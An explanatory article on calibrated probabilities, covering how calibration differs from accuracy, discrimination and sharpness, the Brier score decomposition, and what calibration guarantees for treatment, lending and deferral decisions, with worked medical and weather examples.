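# Calibrated probabilities in high-stakes decisions: when a predicted probability must match its observed frequency

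## What calibration means, and how it differs from accuracy and sharpness

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, a malignant tumour or a default on a loan. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

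Anyone who acts on a predicted probability relies on it matching the observed frequency, often without checking. A surgeon who operates whenever the predicted risk of cancer exceeds 10% accepts up to nine needless operations for each needed one, but that limit holds only if about one in ten patients given a 10% risk have cancer. How close the match must be, and how to check it, depends first on what exactly has to match. "Calibration" covers several conditions of very different strength, and a forecaster can satisfy the usual one while knowing nothing about any particular patient.

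### The definition

Write p for the predicted probability, which in medicine usually goes by the name of predicted risk. A forecaster is calibrated for an event when

P(event | prediction = p) = p

for every p that the forecaster gives out. The vertical bar means "among the cases where". Collect every case that received the prediction p, count how often the event happened, and the share should be p. That share is the observed frequency, and any systematic gap between it and the prediction is miscalibration, whichever way the gap runs. Meteorologists tend to say "reliability" where medical statisticians say "calibration".

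The statistical literature contains many rival definitions of calibration, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, worked out which of them imply which. These relationships are complicated for outcomes with many possible values, such as temperatures or counts. They are much simpler for a yes-or-no event, where at least seven definitions that differ elsewhere reduce to the equation above. The yes-or-no case is also the one where the condition is reasonably easy to check.

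The equation leaves out the circumstances of individual cases. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 explainer from the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, shows this by writing the left-hand side as an average over all the conditions that lead a model to predict p. A calibrated 30% may cover days that each had a 30% chance of rain, or an even mix of days with a 10% chance and days with a 50% chance.

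### An event, or the model's own answer

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "calibration" to mean a different property, confidence calibration. A classifier that sorts photographs into many categories gives each category a probability and answers with the most probable one. That highest probability is the model's confidence. Confidence calibration requires that, among answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, so the event in the equation is now "the model's answer is correct". Resin and colleagues complain of a "perplexing variety of names" in this area. The 2017 paper that popularized the idea called it "perfect calibration", and two later papers use "top-label calibration" to mean different things.

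Confidence calibration is the weaker condition, even when only two answers are possible. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of disease for half the patients and 70% for the other half. Its top answer is "no disease" for the low-risk half and "disease" for the high-risk half, with 70% confidence each time. If the disease occurs in 20% of the low-risk half and 60% of the high-risk half, the model's answers are right for 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which matches its stated confidence. Yet both predicted risks are ten percentage points too high, and a test of confidence calibration would not show this to a doctor who wants to know the risk of disease.

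With three possible answers, more errors can go unnoticed. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecaster always gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the classes occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The forecaster's top answer is right 40% of the time, as stated, but the second class would have been right 50% of the time.

### The curve, its intercept and its slope

The standard picture of calibration is the calibration curve, or reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against predicted probability on the horizontal axis. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than predicted, and a point above it means the event happened more often.

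A model may never give the same number twice, so analysts either group neighbouring predictions, commonly into ten groups of equal size, or draw a smooth curve through the outcomes. A grouped plot's appearance depends on where the groups begin and end. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) proposed an algorithm that finds the groups from the data, so that two analysts with the same data draw the same diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each group weighted by its number of cases.

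Two further numbers summarise the curve. They come from logistic regression, which works with the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), in place of the probability itself. The analyst fits the outcomes to

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a estimated with b fixed at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means that predictions are too high on average, and a positive one means that they are too low. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, or too close to 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.63 and no other miscalibration, predictions of 10% and 90% would correspond to observed frequencies of about 20% and 80%. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the overall event rate.

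"Overconfidence" in the sense of the slope means that predictions are too extreme, that is, too close to 0% or 100%. The ICLR explainer instead uses the word for any prediction above the observed frequency, so a model that predicts 10% when the event occurs 5% of the time would count as overconfident. Under the slope definition, that prediction is not extreme enough, and a prediction of 2% for the same event would be overconfident.

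*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The external validation, meaning a test on patients from another time or place, used 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The predicted risks added up to about 353 malignancies, so the observed number was 1.23 times the expected one. The calibration slope was 0.93, close to ideal, which means the spread of the predictions was about right. But the predictions were too low overall, with an intercept of 0.81, and the calibration curve ran above the diagonal along almost its whole length. An intercept of that size multiplies the odds by about 2.2,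 which turns a prediction of 10% into roughly 20%.

A model for obstructive coronary artery disease erred in the opposite direction, predicting risks that were too high overall and also too extreme. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63 (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

### Four levels

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues ranked these checks by strictness and gave the levels the names that medical statisticians now use.

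Mean calibration asks only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. ADNEX failed it in the validation data.

Weak calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This is a modest requirement, because an ordinary logistic regression always meets it on the data used to fit it, even if the model omits relevant terms. In a simulation in the 2016 paper, the outcome depends on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the model uses the raw value. When the model is fitted to 10,000 simulated patients, its intercept and slope are perfect on those same patients, yet a flexible calibration curve bends away from the diagonal. Leaving out a strong interaction between two predictors has a similar effect. The intercept and slope are more informative on new patients, where fitting the model does not guarantee their values.

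Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by "calibration", requires that P(event | prediction = p) = p. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four should have the disease.

Strong calibration requires the prediction to equal the observed frequency for every combination of predictor values. To show how it differs from moderate calibration, Van Calster and colleagues tested a model with four predictors, two of which had too much weight and two too little. Its calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the points for individual combinations of predictor values were scattered on both sides, so the same predicted risk was too high for some patients and too low for others.

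"A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined: from utopia to empirical data" calls strong calibration utopian. It requires a model of exactly the right form, with every curve and interaction correct, and nobody could verify it in ordinary data. The paper's simulation used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a validation set of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. Observed frequencies came close to predicted risks only when the model was built on ten million simulated patients and tested on another ten million. The paper recommends aiming for moderate calibration instead. Even strong calibration is relative to the predictors in the model, since patients who match on all of them can still differ in something nobody measured.

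The labels can be confusing because Resin and colleagues describe the condition that Van Calster's group calls moderate as the strongest there is. The two papers agree about the mathematics, but Resin and colleagues follow the statistician Philip Dawid in judging calibration from predictions and outcomes alone, without looking at the predictors.

Van Calster and colleagues also explain why mean calibration is not enough on its own, since a model can achieve it by assigning every patient the overall event rate. The same objection applies to moderate calibration, though they do not extend it that far. Every patient gets the same prediction, and the event happens to exactly that share of patients. (The calibration slope is undefined because the predictions do not vary.) Calibration therefore cannot describe what is wrong with this model.

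### Accuracy, discrimination, sharpness and resolution

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 will have some event. Forecaster A gives everyone a 20% risk. Forecaster B uses a test that splits the patients in half, and gives one half a 5% risk and the other 35%. Both predictions are correct, with 25 events in the low half and 175 in the high half. Forecaster C uses the same test but gives the two halves risks of 1% and 60%.

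A and B are calibrated. C's predictions are four points too low for one half and 25 points too high for the other, which gives an ECE of 14.5 points. Its average prediction is 30.5%, against an event rate of 20%. Its calibration intercept is about −0.83 and its slope about 0.47. The Innsbruck model shows the same pattern, so C is not much of an exaggeration.

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right at a stated cut-off. With the cut-off at 50%, neither A nor B ever predicts the event, so both are right about the 800 patients who stay well, an accuracy of 80%. C predicts the event for 500 patients and is right about 650 in all, or 65%. At a 30% cut-off, B flags the higher-risk half, and its accuracy falls to 65% while A's stays at 80%. Accuracy therefore rates B no better than A at the first cut-off and worse at the second, even though B has learned to distinguish higher-risk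 patients from lower-risk ones and A has not.

This is a general weakness of accuracy at cut-offs away from 50%, where better probabilities can lower it. ADNEX had an accuracy of 79% at the 10% cut-off that clinicians often recommend. Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model, using the new outcomes to adjust its outputs towards the observed frequencies. The calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and the measures of overall fit improved, but accuracy fell.

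Discrimination is the ability to rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure, the AUC or c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for A and 0.73 for both B and C, which rank the patients identically. Because the AUC depends only on this order, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then seem safe.

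Two models with nearly equal AUCs can therefore differ considerably in calibration. In a test on two million British patients, the cardiovascular risk models QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. According to Van Calster and colleagues, QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

Sharpness is how far the predictions spread from the overall event rate. A has no sharpness, B's predictions lie 15 points either side of the event rate, and C's lie 19 points below it and 40 above. One can measure sharpness before knowing any outcomes, so it is not a merit by itself.

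Resolution is the corresponding spread in the outcomes, meaning how far the observed frequencies differ between groups of cases with different predictions. For B and C, those frequencies are 5% and 35%. The probabilities the forecaster assigned to the groups do not affect resolution. Discrimination is a closely related concept. According to DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality*, a guide from an American centre for testing weather forecasts, resolution compares the outcomes that followed different forecasts, while discrimination compares the forecasts that came before different outcomes.

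### The Brier score and its parts

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a single score that reflects both calibration and resolution. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters who published whatever would score well instead of what they believed. His score averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his score ranges from 0 to 2. The modern version counts only the event and ranges from 0 to 1. In both versions, a lower score is better.

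Why the score discourages gaming takes one line of algebra. If the event happens with frequency q and the forecaster says p each time, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when p equals q, so the forecaster expects to do best by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

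The same line of algebra shows what the score contains. Sort the cases into groups by their prediction. Let group k hold a share w of all cases, with prediction p and observed frequency o, and let ō be the overall event rate. Within each group the average squared error is (p − o)² + o(1 − o), so over all groups

Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² + Σ w·o(1 − o).

The first sum is miscalibration, the average squared distance of the calibration curve from the diagonal. The second can be taken further. Because the group frequencies average out to ō,

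Σ w·o(1 − o) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w(o − ō)².

What the second sum contains, then, is a quantity that depends only on how common the event is, minus the spread of the group frequencies around the overall rate, which is resolution. Putting the pieces together:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty,

where uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, published this split, and it became standard in weather forecasting. It is not peculiar to squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every proper score divides in the same way, and that a better-informed forecaster, in a precise sense of "informed", gains on the resolution term.

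For the thousand patients, uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. A has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score is also 0.160. B has a resolution of 0.15² = 0.0225, since both halves lie 15 points from the overall rate, and its score is 0.160 − 0.0225 = 0.1375. C has the same resolution, but its predictions are off by 4 points in one half and 25 in the other. Its miscalibration is the average of 0.04² and 0.25², or 0.032, which raises its score to about 0.170.

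| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the two halves | 20%, 20% | 5%, 35% | 1%, 60% |
| Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.1375 | 0.170 |

So C can tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones and is the sharpest of the three, but has a worse Brier score than A, who knows nothing about individual patients. The Brier score also doesn't measure the consequences of treating patients based on C's 60%.

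Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the three terms by comparing forecast scores. Recalibrating a forecast means replacing each prediction with the frequency observed after it. Miscalibration is the original forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the event rate, and resolution is uncertainty minus the recalibrated forecast's score. In this example, A is the constant forecaster, and recalibrating C gives B.

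C's poor score can be corrected. Given enough outcomes, someone can replace its 1% forecasts with 5% and its 60% forecasts with 35%, which makes C the best forecaster of the three. This kind of correction won't help A. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A miscalibrated model that ranks cases well may therefore be more useful than a calibrated one that ranks them badly, if the user has the outcomes needed to correct it. Without those outcomes, the calibrated model is more useful, as the scores of A and C show.

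With real data, the split is somewhat less clear because the miscalibration term depends on the recalibration method. Siegert analyzed 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Their Brier score was 0.139. Sorting the forecasts into five bins gave a miscalibration of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125, while recalibrating the same forecasts by logistic regression gave 0.010 and 0.113.

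### Sharpness, subject to calibration

For a calibrated forecaster, the observed frequency in each group equals the prediction, so the frequencies and predictions have the same spread. Resolution therefore equals sharpness, and the Brier score is uncertainty minus sharpness. Among calibrated forecasters of the same yes-or-no events, the sharper one always has the better score, which is why B beats A.

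Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made this a general principle for judging forecasts: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They had in mind continuous quantities such as wind speed, where the forecast is a whole distribution. The identity above is not enough to establish the principle in that setting, and they offered it as a conjecture. Their argument began with a simulation of 10,000 rounds, each of which drew a "state of the atmosphere" at random and then an outcome that varied around that state. An ideal forecaster knew the state and predicted the right distribution. A climatological forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, which is A's strategy applied to the weather. Two more forecasters had built-in biases. The standard check of calibration at the time was a histogram of where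 the outcomes fell within the predicted distributions, which should be flat, and it looked flat for all four forecasters.

A calibration test alone could not identify the expert. The words "subject to" are just as important, because ranking by sharpness alone would put C first.

Brier made both points in 1950. He compared 85 forecasts of rain with what happened. When the forecast was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time; when it was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. He concluded that the forecaster had some skill but ought to adjust the scale, and the same advice applies to C. He added that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster used the extreme probability classes, as well as how closely the forecasts matched the observed frequencies.

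The point also applies to a model's confidence in its own answers. ICLR Blogposts describes a hypothetical image classifier that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence on every image. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't help someone decide which images to send to an expert, because it is the same for every image. The same explainer notes that such a model does have one use, which is that its average accuracy can be estimated from its confidences without labeling any images.

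### What one outcome can show

B has the best Brier score over the thousand patients but not on any single patient. Suppose a patient in the high half, to whom A gave 20%, B 35% and C 60%, has the event. C then scores best, with 0.16 against 0.42 for B and 0.64 for A, although only C's probabilities are miscalibrated. If the patient had stayed well, A would have scored best. In the low half, C scores best when the patient stays well, and A does when the event happens.

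Forecasters A and B can both be calibrated even though A gives the patient 20% and B gives 35%, because A's number describes all 1,000 patients and B's describes 500 of them. The definition of calibration can't establish that either number is the patient's own risk, and a further test might split B's 500 into smaller groups with different risks.

A single outcome therefore cannot confirm or refute calibration, a point that opens the discussion of calibration in lecture slides from CUSO, a Swiss doctoral programme. Of the 500 patients who got B's 35%, 175 should have the event and 325 should not, so either outcome in one patient is consistent with the prediction. The only exceptions are predictions of exactly 0 or 1, which one contrary case can discredit. Checking any other prediction requires many cases with the same or similar predictions, and how many is a separate statistical question.

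## What mathematics proves about acting on a calibrated probability

### The risk threshold

A doctor must treat some patients and leave others alone before anyone knows who will have the event. Treating a patient who would have had it brings a benefit B, compared with doing nothing. Treating a patient who would have stayed well does a harm H, measured in the same units. If the event has probability p, the average gain from treating is

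pB − (1 − p)H.

Acting on a probability p has a positive expected benefit exactly when p is greater than H/(H + B), the risk threshold, where H is the harm of acting needlessly and B is the benefit of acting when needed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A surgeon who operates above a 10% risk of cancer implicitly holds that the benefit of a needed operation is nine times the harm of a needless one. Gopalan and Hu (2025) give an everyday example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of recent theory. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is at least 10%.

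If B is 1 and H is 2/3, the threshold is 40%. Forecaster C gave a 60% risk to 500 patients, of whom only 35% had the event. A doctor who believes the 60% expects to gain 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.33 per patient treated. The actual result is 0.35 × 1 − 0.65 × 2/3, a loss of 0.08. Over the 500 patients, the doctor expects to gain 167 but loses 42. C's advice is worse at this threshold than that of Forecaster A, who cannot tell one patient from another and gives everyone a 20% risk, because a doctor following A would have treated nobody and lost nothing.

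For a group of patients with observed frequency q, the average gain from treating can be rewritten as

(H + B) × (q − threshold).

The prediction does not appear in this formula. It affects the result only by putting the group above or below the threshold, so C's errors do damage only when the threshold lies between 1% and 5% or between 35% and 60%. With a threshold of 30%, a doctor using C treats the same 500 patients as a doctor using the calibrated forecaster B and gets the same result, but expects six times the actual gain.

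### No surprises and no regrets

C's user can therefore choose the wrong action or expect the wrong result. Perfect calibration rules out both. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls these guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises", respectively. They hold for any number of possible actions, as long as the payoff depends only on the action and on whether the event happens.

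The proof is short. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff of action a if the event happens and u(a, 0) the payoff if it does not. Collect all the cases with prediction p. A rule that sees only the prediction takes the same action in all of them. Because the predictions are calibrated, the event happens in a share p of these cases, and the average payoff is

p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

Someone who took p at face value would have written the same expression before seeing any outcomes. Averaging over all the groups gives "no surprises" for every rule based on the predictions, including bad ones.

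"No regrets" follows from the same expression. Taking p at face value means choosing the action that maximizes the expression. Since the expression is also the true average payoff in the group, no other action would do better there. A rule based only on the predictions can only pick an action or a random mix of actions for each group, and a random mix cannot beat the best action. So no such rule beats taking the predictions at face value.

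A bank deciding on loans can use both guarantees. As ICLR Blogposts explains, a bank with calibrated default probabilities can set its cut-off without any records of past defaults, at the point where the expected profit on a loan falls to zero, and can then estimate its total profit from the predictions for new applicants. Hospitals often need such estimates too. They may be unable to follow up all their patients, so outcomes often arrive late or never, as Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*.

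### From good decisions back to calibration

The converse also holds. In the late 1990s, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that predictions are calibrated if and only if every decision maker who trusts them, whatever their payoffs, has no swap regret. Swap regret is the amount a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another in hindsight. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a calibrated forecast that gives a 20% chance of rain on half the days and 80% on the rest. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time. Leaving it at home on the 80% days or carrying it on the 20% days would be worse, so this person has no swap regret.

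One decision maker is enough to prove the converse. Suppose this person names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a utility of 1 − (a − outcome)². If they trust a predicted probability p, they name p. If the observed frequency in cases with that prediction was o, naming o instead would have raised their average utility in those cases by (p − o)². Averaged over all cases, this improvement is the miscalibration term of the Brier score. It is zero only if every prediction equals its observed frequency, so any miscalibration leaves this person with swap regret.

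Swap regret is a much less sensitive test of calibration when a doctor has only two possible actions. Suppose half the patients receive a predicted risk of 60% and half receive 70%, while the observed frequencies are 40% and 90%. With a threshold of 50%, the doctor treats everyone. The doctor's swap regret is zero because 65% of the patients have the event, so treating no one would be worse. Yet treating only the patients with a prediction of 70% would have been better. The theorem's condition covers *every* decision maker because one doctor can have no swap regret even when the predictions are miscalibrated.

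### Pricing the error

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much payoff they can lose to miscalibration. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure this with the calibration decision loss (CDL). For a decision whose payoffs all lie between 0 and 1, the loss from miscalibration is the average payoff from trusting recalibrated predictions minus the average payoff from trusting the original ones. The CDL is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs in that range. If the CDL is small, any user with such payoffs loses little from miscalibration, including users the forecaster knows nothing about. The comparison lets a user respond differently to 60% and 70% even if both first led to the same action, so the CDL includes the loss from the doctor's mistake in the last example.

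The more familiar ECE bounds this loss from both sides:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

C has an ECE of 0.145, so its CDL can be no higher than 0.29. One decision comes fairly close to that limit. If B is 2/3, H is 1 and the threshold is just below 60%, the doctor treats C's high-risk half. Each treatment then loses about 0.42 on average, or 0.21 per patient across all thousand.

The two bounds are far apart, and both are attainable. Gopalan and Hu describe two predictors with the same ECE. One always predicts 50% for an event that happens slightly more often, say 55% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.05. At even odds, a prediction of 50% gives no reason to prefer either side, so someone who trusts it may bet against the event every time and win 45% of the bets instead of 55%, for a CDL of 0.10. (*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states the upper bound without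 the factor of 2, but this example shows that the factor is needed.) The other predictor spreads its predictions evenly over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and each is five points too high. Its ECE is also 0.05, but any one threshold lies between prediction and frequency for only about 5% of cases, and its CDL is about 0.0026, so the first predictor's CDL is nearly forty times as large.

A particular user can lose nothing from miscalibration. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 40% when it rains 20% of the time and 60% when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts.

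A tiny calibration error can also lead to consistently wrong decisions. Hartline and colleagues imagine a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated, at a constant 50%. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and get wet on every rainy one. Hartline and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the forecasts, which removes the misleading pattern and brings the forecaster close to a harmless 50%. The mathematics therefore gives no universal tolerance for miscalibration in percentage points, because the harm depends on how many cases lie close to a threshold that someone uses, and on which way the forecasts err. Estimating the CDL from a finite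 set of outcomes is a separate problem.

### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees compare a rule only with other rules that use the same predictions, so a better forecast could still lead to better decisions. Forecasters A and B are both calibrated, but with the treatment benefit B set to 1 and a threshold of 30%, a doctor who relies on forecaster A treats none of the thousand patients. The outcomes match that doctor's expectations, and no other rule based only on "20%" for each patient would have done better. A doctor who relies on forecaster B treats the higher-risk half and gains about 36 units in total. Gopalan and colleagues describe calibration as "strictly weaker" than knowing the true probability given everything the model observes.

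A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the overall event rate in advance. Hu and Wu recount a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra in which a forecaster predicts rain each day using only past forecasts and outcomes, while an adversary picks the weather to make the forecasts look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can keep the ECE at one half or more by choosing sun whenever the forecast is above 50% and rain otherwise. But a forecaster who draws each prediction at random from a suitable distribution can drive the expected ECE towards zero over a long enough run. Long-run calibration alone is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the next day's weather.

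The distinction is especially confusing when a model is supposed to hand difficult cases to a human. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) motivates calibration with the example of an automated diagnosis system that passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low. A post in ICLR Blogposts objects that calibration alone does not identify the difficult cases. Besides the classifier that reports 50% confidence on every image, it describes three others that are also right half the time overall. To compare them, suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and deferring to an expert has a loss of 0.45. A user who treats the model's confidence as its probability of being right then keeps its answer when that confidence is above 55%.

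| Confidence on the two halves of the images | Accuracy on the two halves | Sent to the expert | Expected cost per image | Actual cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | all | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | half | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | half | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 90%, 70% | 80%, 20% | none | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The first three classifiers are perfectly calibrated, so the user's average loss matches what the confidences predicted. How much the model reduces that loss depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last classifier separates them as well as the third, but its confidence is so inflated that no images go to the expert, and the loss is higher than if all of them did. Raising the cut-off to 80% would completely fix this, but nobody could know to do that without checking some of the classifier's answers.

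Guo and colleagues were partly right, because calibration makes the confidence at a deferral cut-off match how often the model is right at that confidence. Zhao and colleagues proved an exact version of this, showing that confidence calibration is equivalent to accurate loss estimates in every decision where the model either answers or says "I don't know" at a fixed loss. But a hospital that wants the model's mistakes to reach a doctor must also measure whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

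### Requirements fitted to the decision

Full calibration protects every possible user, but it is often unachievable for predictions with many possible outcomes. A model that distinguishes seven skin conditions gives each image seven probabilities. Full calibration requires that, among images with the same seven probabilities, the conditions occur in those proportions. Few images share all seven, and the amount of data needed to check full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

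Zhao and colleagues observed that a hospital choosing between a few actions does not need every predicted probability to match its observed frequency. Their requirement, decision calibration, is that for each decision in a given set, the average loss calculated from the predictions equals the average loss that follows. If there are three possible treatments, any rule for choosing between them divides the predictions into three regions, and the average prediction in each region only has to match the average outcome there. Errors within a region can cancel out because every prediction in it leads to the same treatment.

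The simplest case is a yes-or-no event with one fixed threshold. If the average prediction matches the observed frequency among treated patients, and separately among untreated ones, the doctor gets the expected result and has no swap regret. This match is far easier to check than a whole calibration curve, but it may not hold for a doctor with another threshold, who would divide the patients differently. Requiring it at every threshold amounts to full calibration, so for yes-or-no events the check is easier only when the threshold is known in advance.

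Zhao and colleagues proved that, even when the losses from each decision are unknown, the data needed to achieve decision calibration grow only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions. Their algorithm finds the division of the predictions with the largest average errors, shifts the predictions in each region to remove those errors, and repeats until the errors are below a chosen tolerance. They tested it on a network that classifies skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. Before the correction, a hospital's loss from using the network's probabilities to decide whether to treat was generally much greater than those probabilities implied. After the correction, the actual and implied losses were close, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The correction also helped on photographs with 1,000 categories, but less, and it was more prone to overfitting.

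Threshold calibration applies the same idea to forecasts of a quantity. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider a hospital that books a new patient when a current one is likely to leave soon. The forecast for each current patient is a distribution over lengths of stay. The usual requirement, average calibration, is that across all patients, 10% of stays fall below their forecasts' 10th percentile, 20% fall below the 20th percentile, and so on.

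Average calibration can still badly mislead the hospital. Suppose every patient has a 60% chance of leaving within three days, but the forecast is 80% for half of them and 40% for the rest. The errors can cancel so that average calibration holds. If the hospital books new patients only against the 80% forecasts, it expects 20% of those beds to still be occupied, but 40% are. Threshold calibration prevents this error by requiring average calibration separately among patients whose forecast leads to a booking and among those whose forecast does not, for every cut-off in days and in probability. Sahoo and colleagues proved that this is necessary and sufficient for accurate loss estimates in all decisions of this kind.

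In Sahoo and colleagues' tests on hospital records and other data, recalibrating for thresholds reduced the difference between predicted and actual losses the most. Recalibrating for the average did not reliably reduce it. The strictest requirement, calibration among cases with the same forecast distribution, sometimes increased it, apparently because too few cases had similar enough forecasts to learn from. Sahoo and colleagues also warn against reading too much into threshold calibration, since a forecaster who gives every patient the hospital's overall distribution of lengths of stay satisfies it.

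### When the numbers need not match

Some users need only the order of the predictions. A clinic with 100 places on a prevention programme can offer them to the 100 patients with the highest predictions, however inflated those predictions are. But whether the programme is worth running depends on how many of the 100 would have had the event without it.

Other decision-makers can learn their cut-off from outcomes. ICLR Blogposts argues that if a score rises whenever the true probability rises, any cut-off on the probability corresponds to a cut-off on the score that selects the same cases. A bank with enough records can therefore try different cut-offs, compare the profits and keep the best one, even if a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of default. A bank without such records would be hurt by miscalibration, turning away profitable customers if the scores overstate the chance of default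 and lending to too many people who will not repay if they understate it.

The argument assumes that the score ranks cases correctly by risk. If the event happens to 40% of patients with a low score, 20% with a middle score and 90% with a high score, no single cut-off separates the patients whose risk is above a 30% threshold from the rest. Even if the ranking is correct, a tuned cut-off suits only one balance of harm and benefit. If a treatment becomes safer, the user of a calibrated model recalculates H/(H + B), while the user of an uncalibrated score has to go back to the outcome data to find a new cut-off. Tuning therefore suits a single organisation with one stable decision and good records. A risk calculator that thousands of doctors use with different patients and treatments has to give probabilities they can use without adjustment.

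### A single irreversible choice

All these guarantees concern averages. A patient who may lose a kidney has one operation, and may reasonably ask why the average result over hundreds of other people should decide their case. Zhao and colleagues caution that decision calibration guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

The standard argument for acting on a probability in a single case comes from expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks those gambles by their expected utility. This holds even for a gamble taken only once. The theory accounts for irreversibility by counting it as part of the harm. If a needless operation would be nine times as bad as a needed one would be good, operating is worthwhile only when the probability that the patient needs it is above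 90%, whether there is one patient or a thousand.

This reply justifies the threshold but does not settle which probability to compare with it. Calibration supports using the model's probability when nobody knows anything else about the patient. A surgeon who has relevant information the model lacks has a reason to depart from that probability, and the "no regrets" guarantee does not count against doing so. The reply is also a weak argument for people who reject the consistency conditions, or who would give up some average benefit for protection against a bad result.

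Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, developed an alternative for such people. Instead of a probability, the model supplies a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 98%. Conformal prediction can build these sets from any model's outputs and a sample of labelled cases, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. For each action, the user finds the worst outcome in the set, then takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

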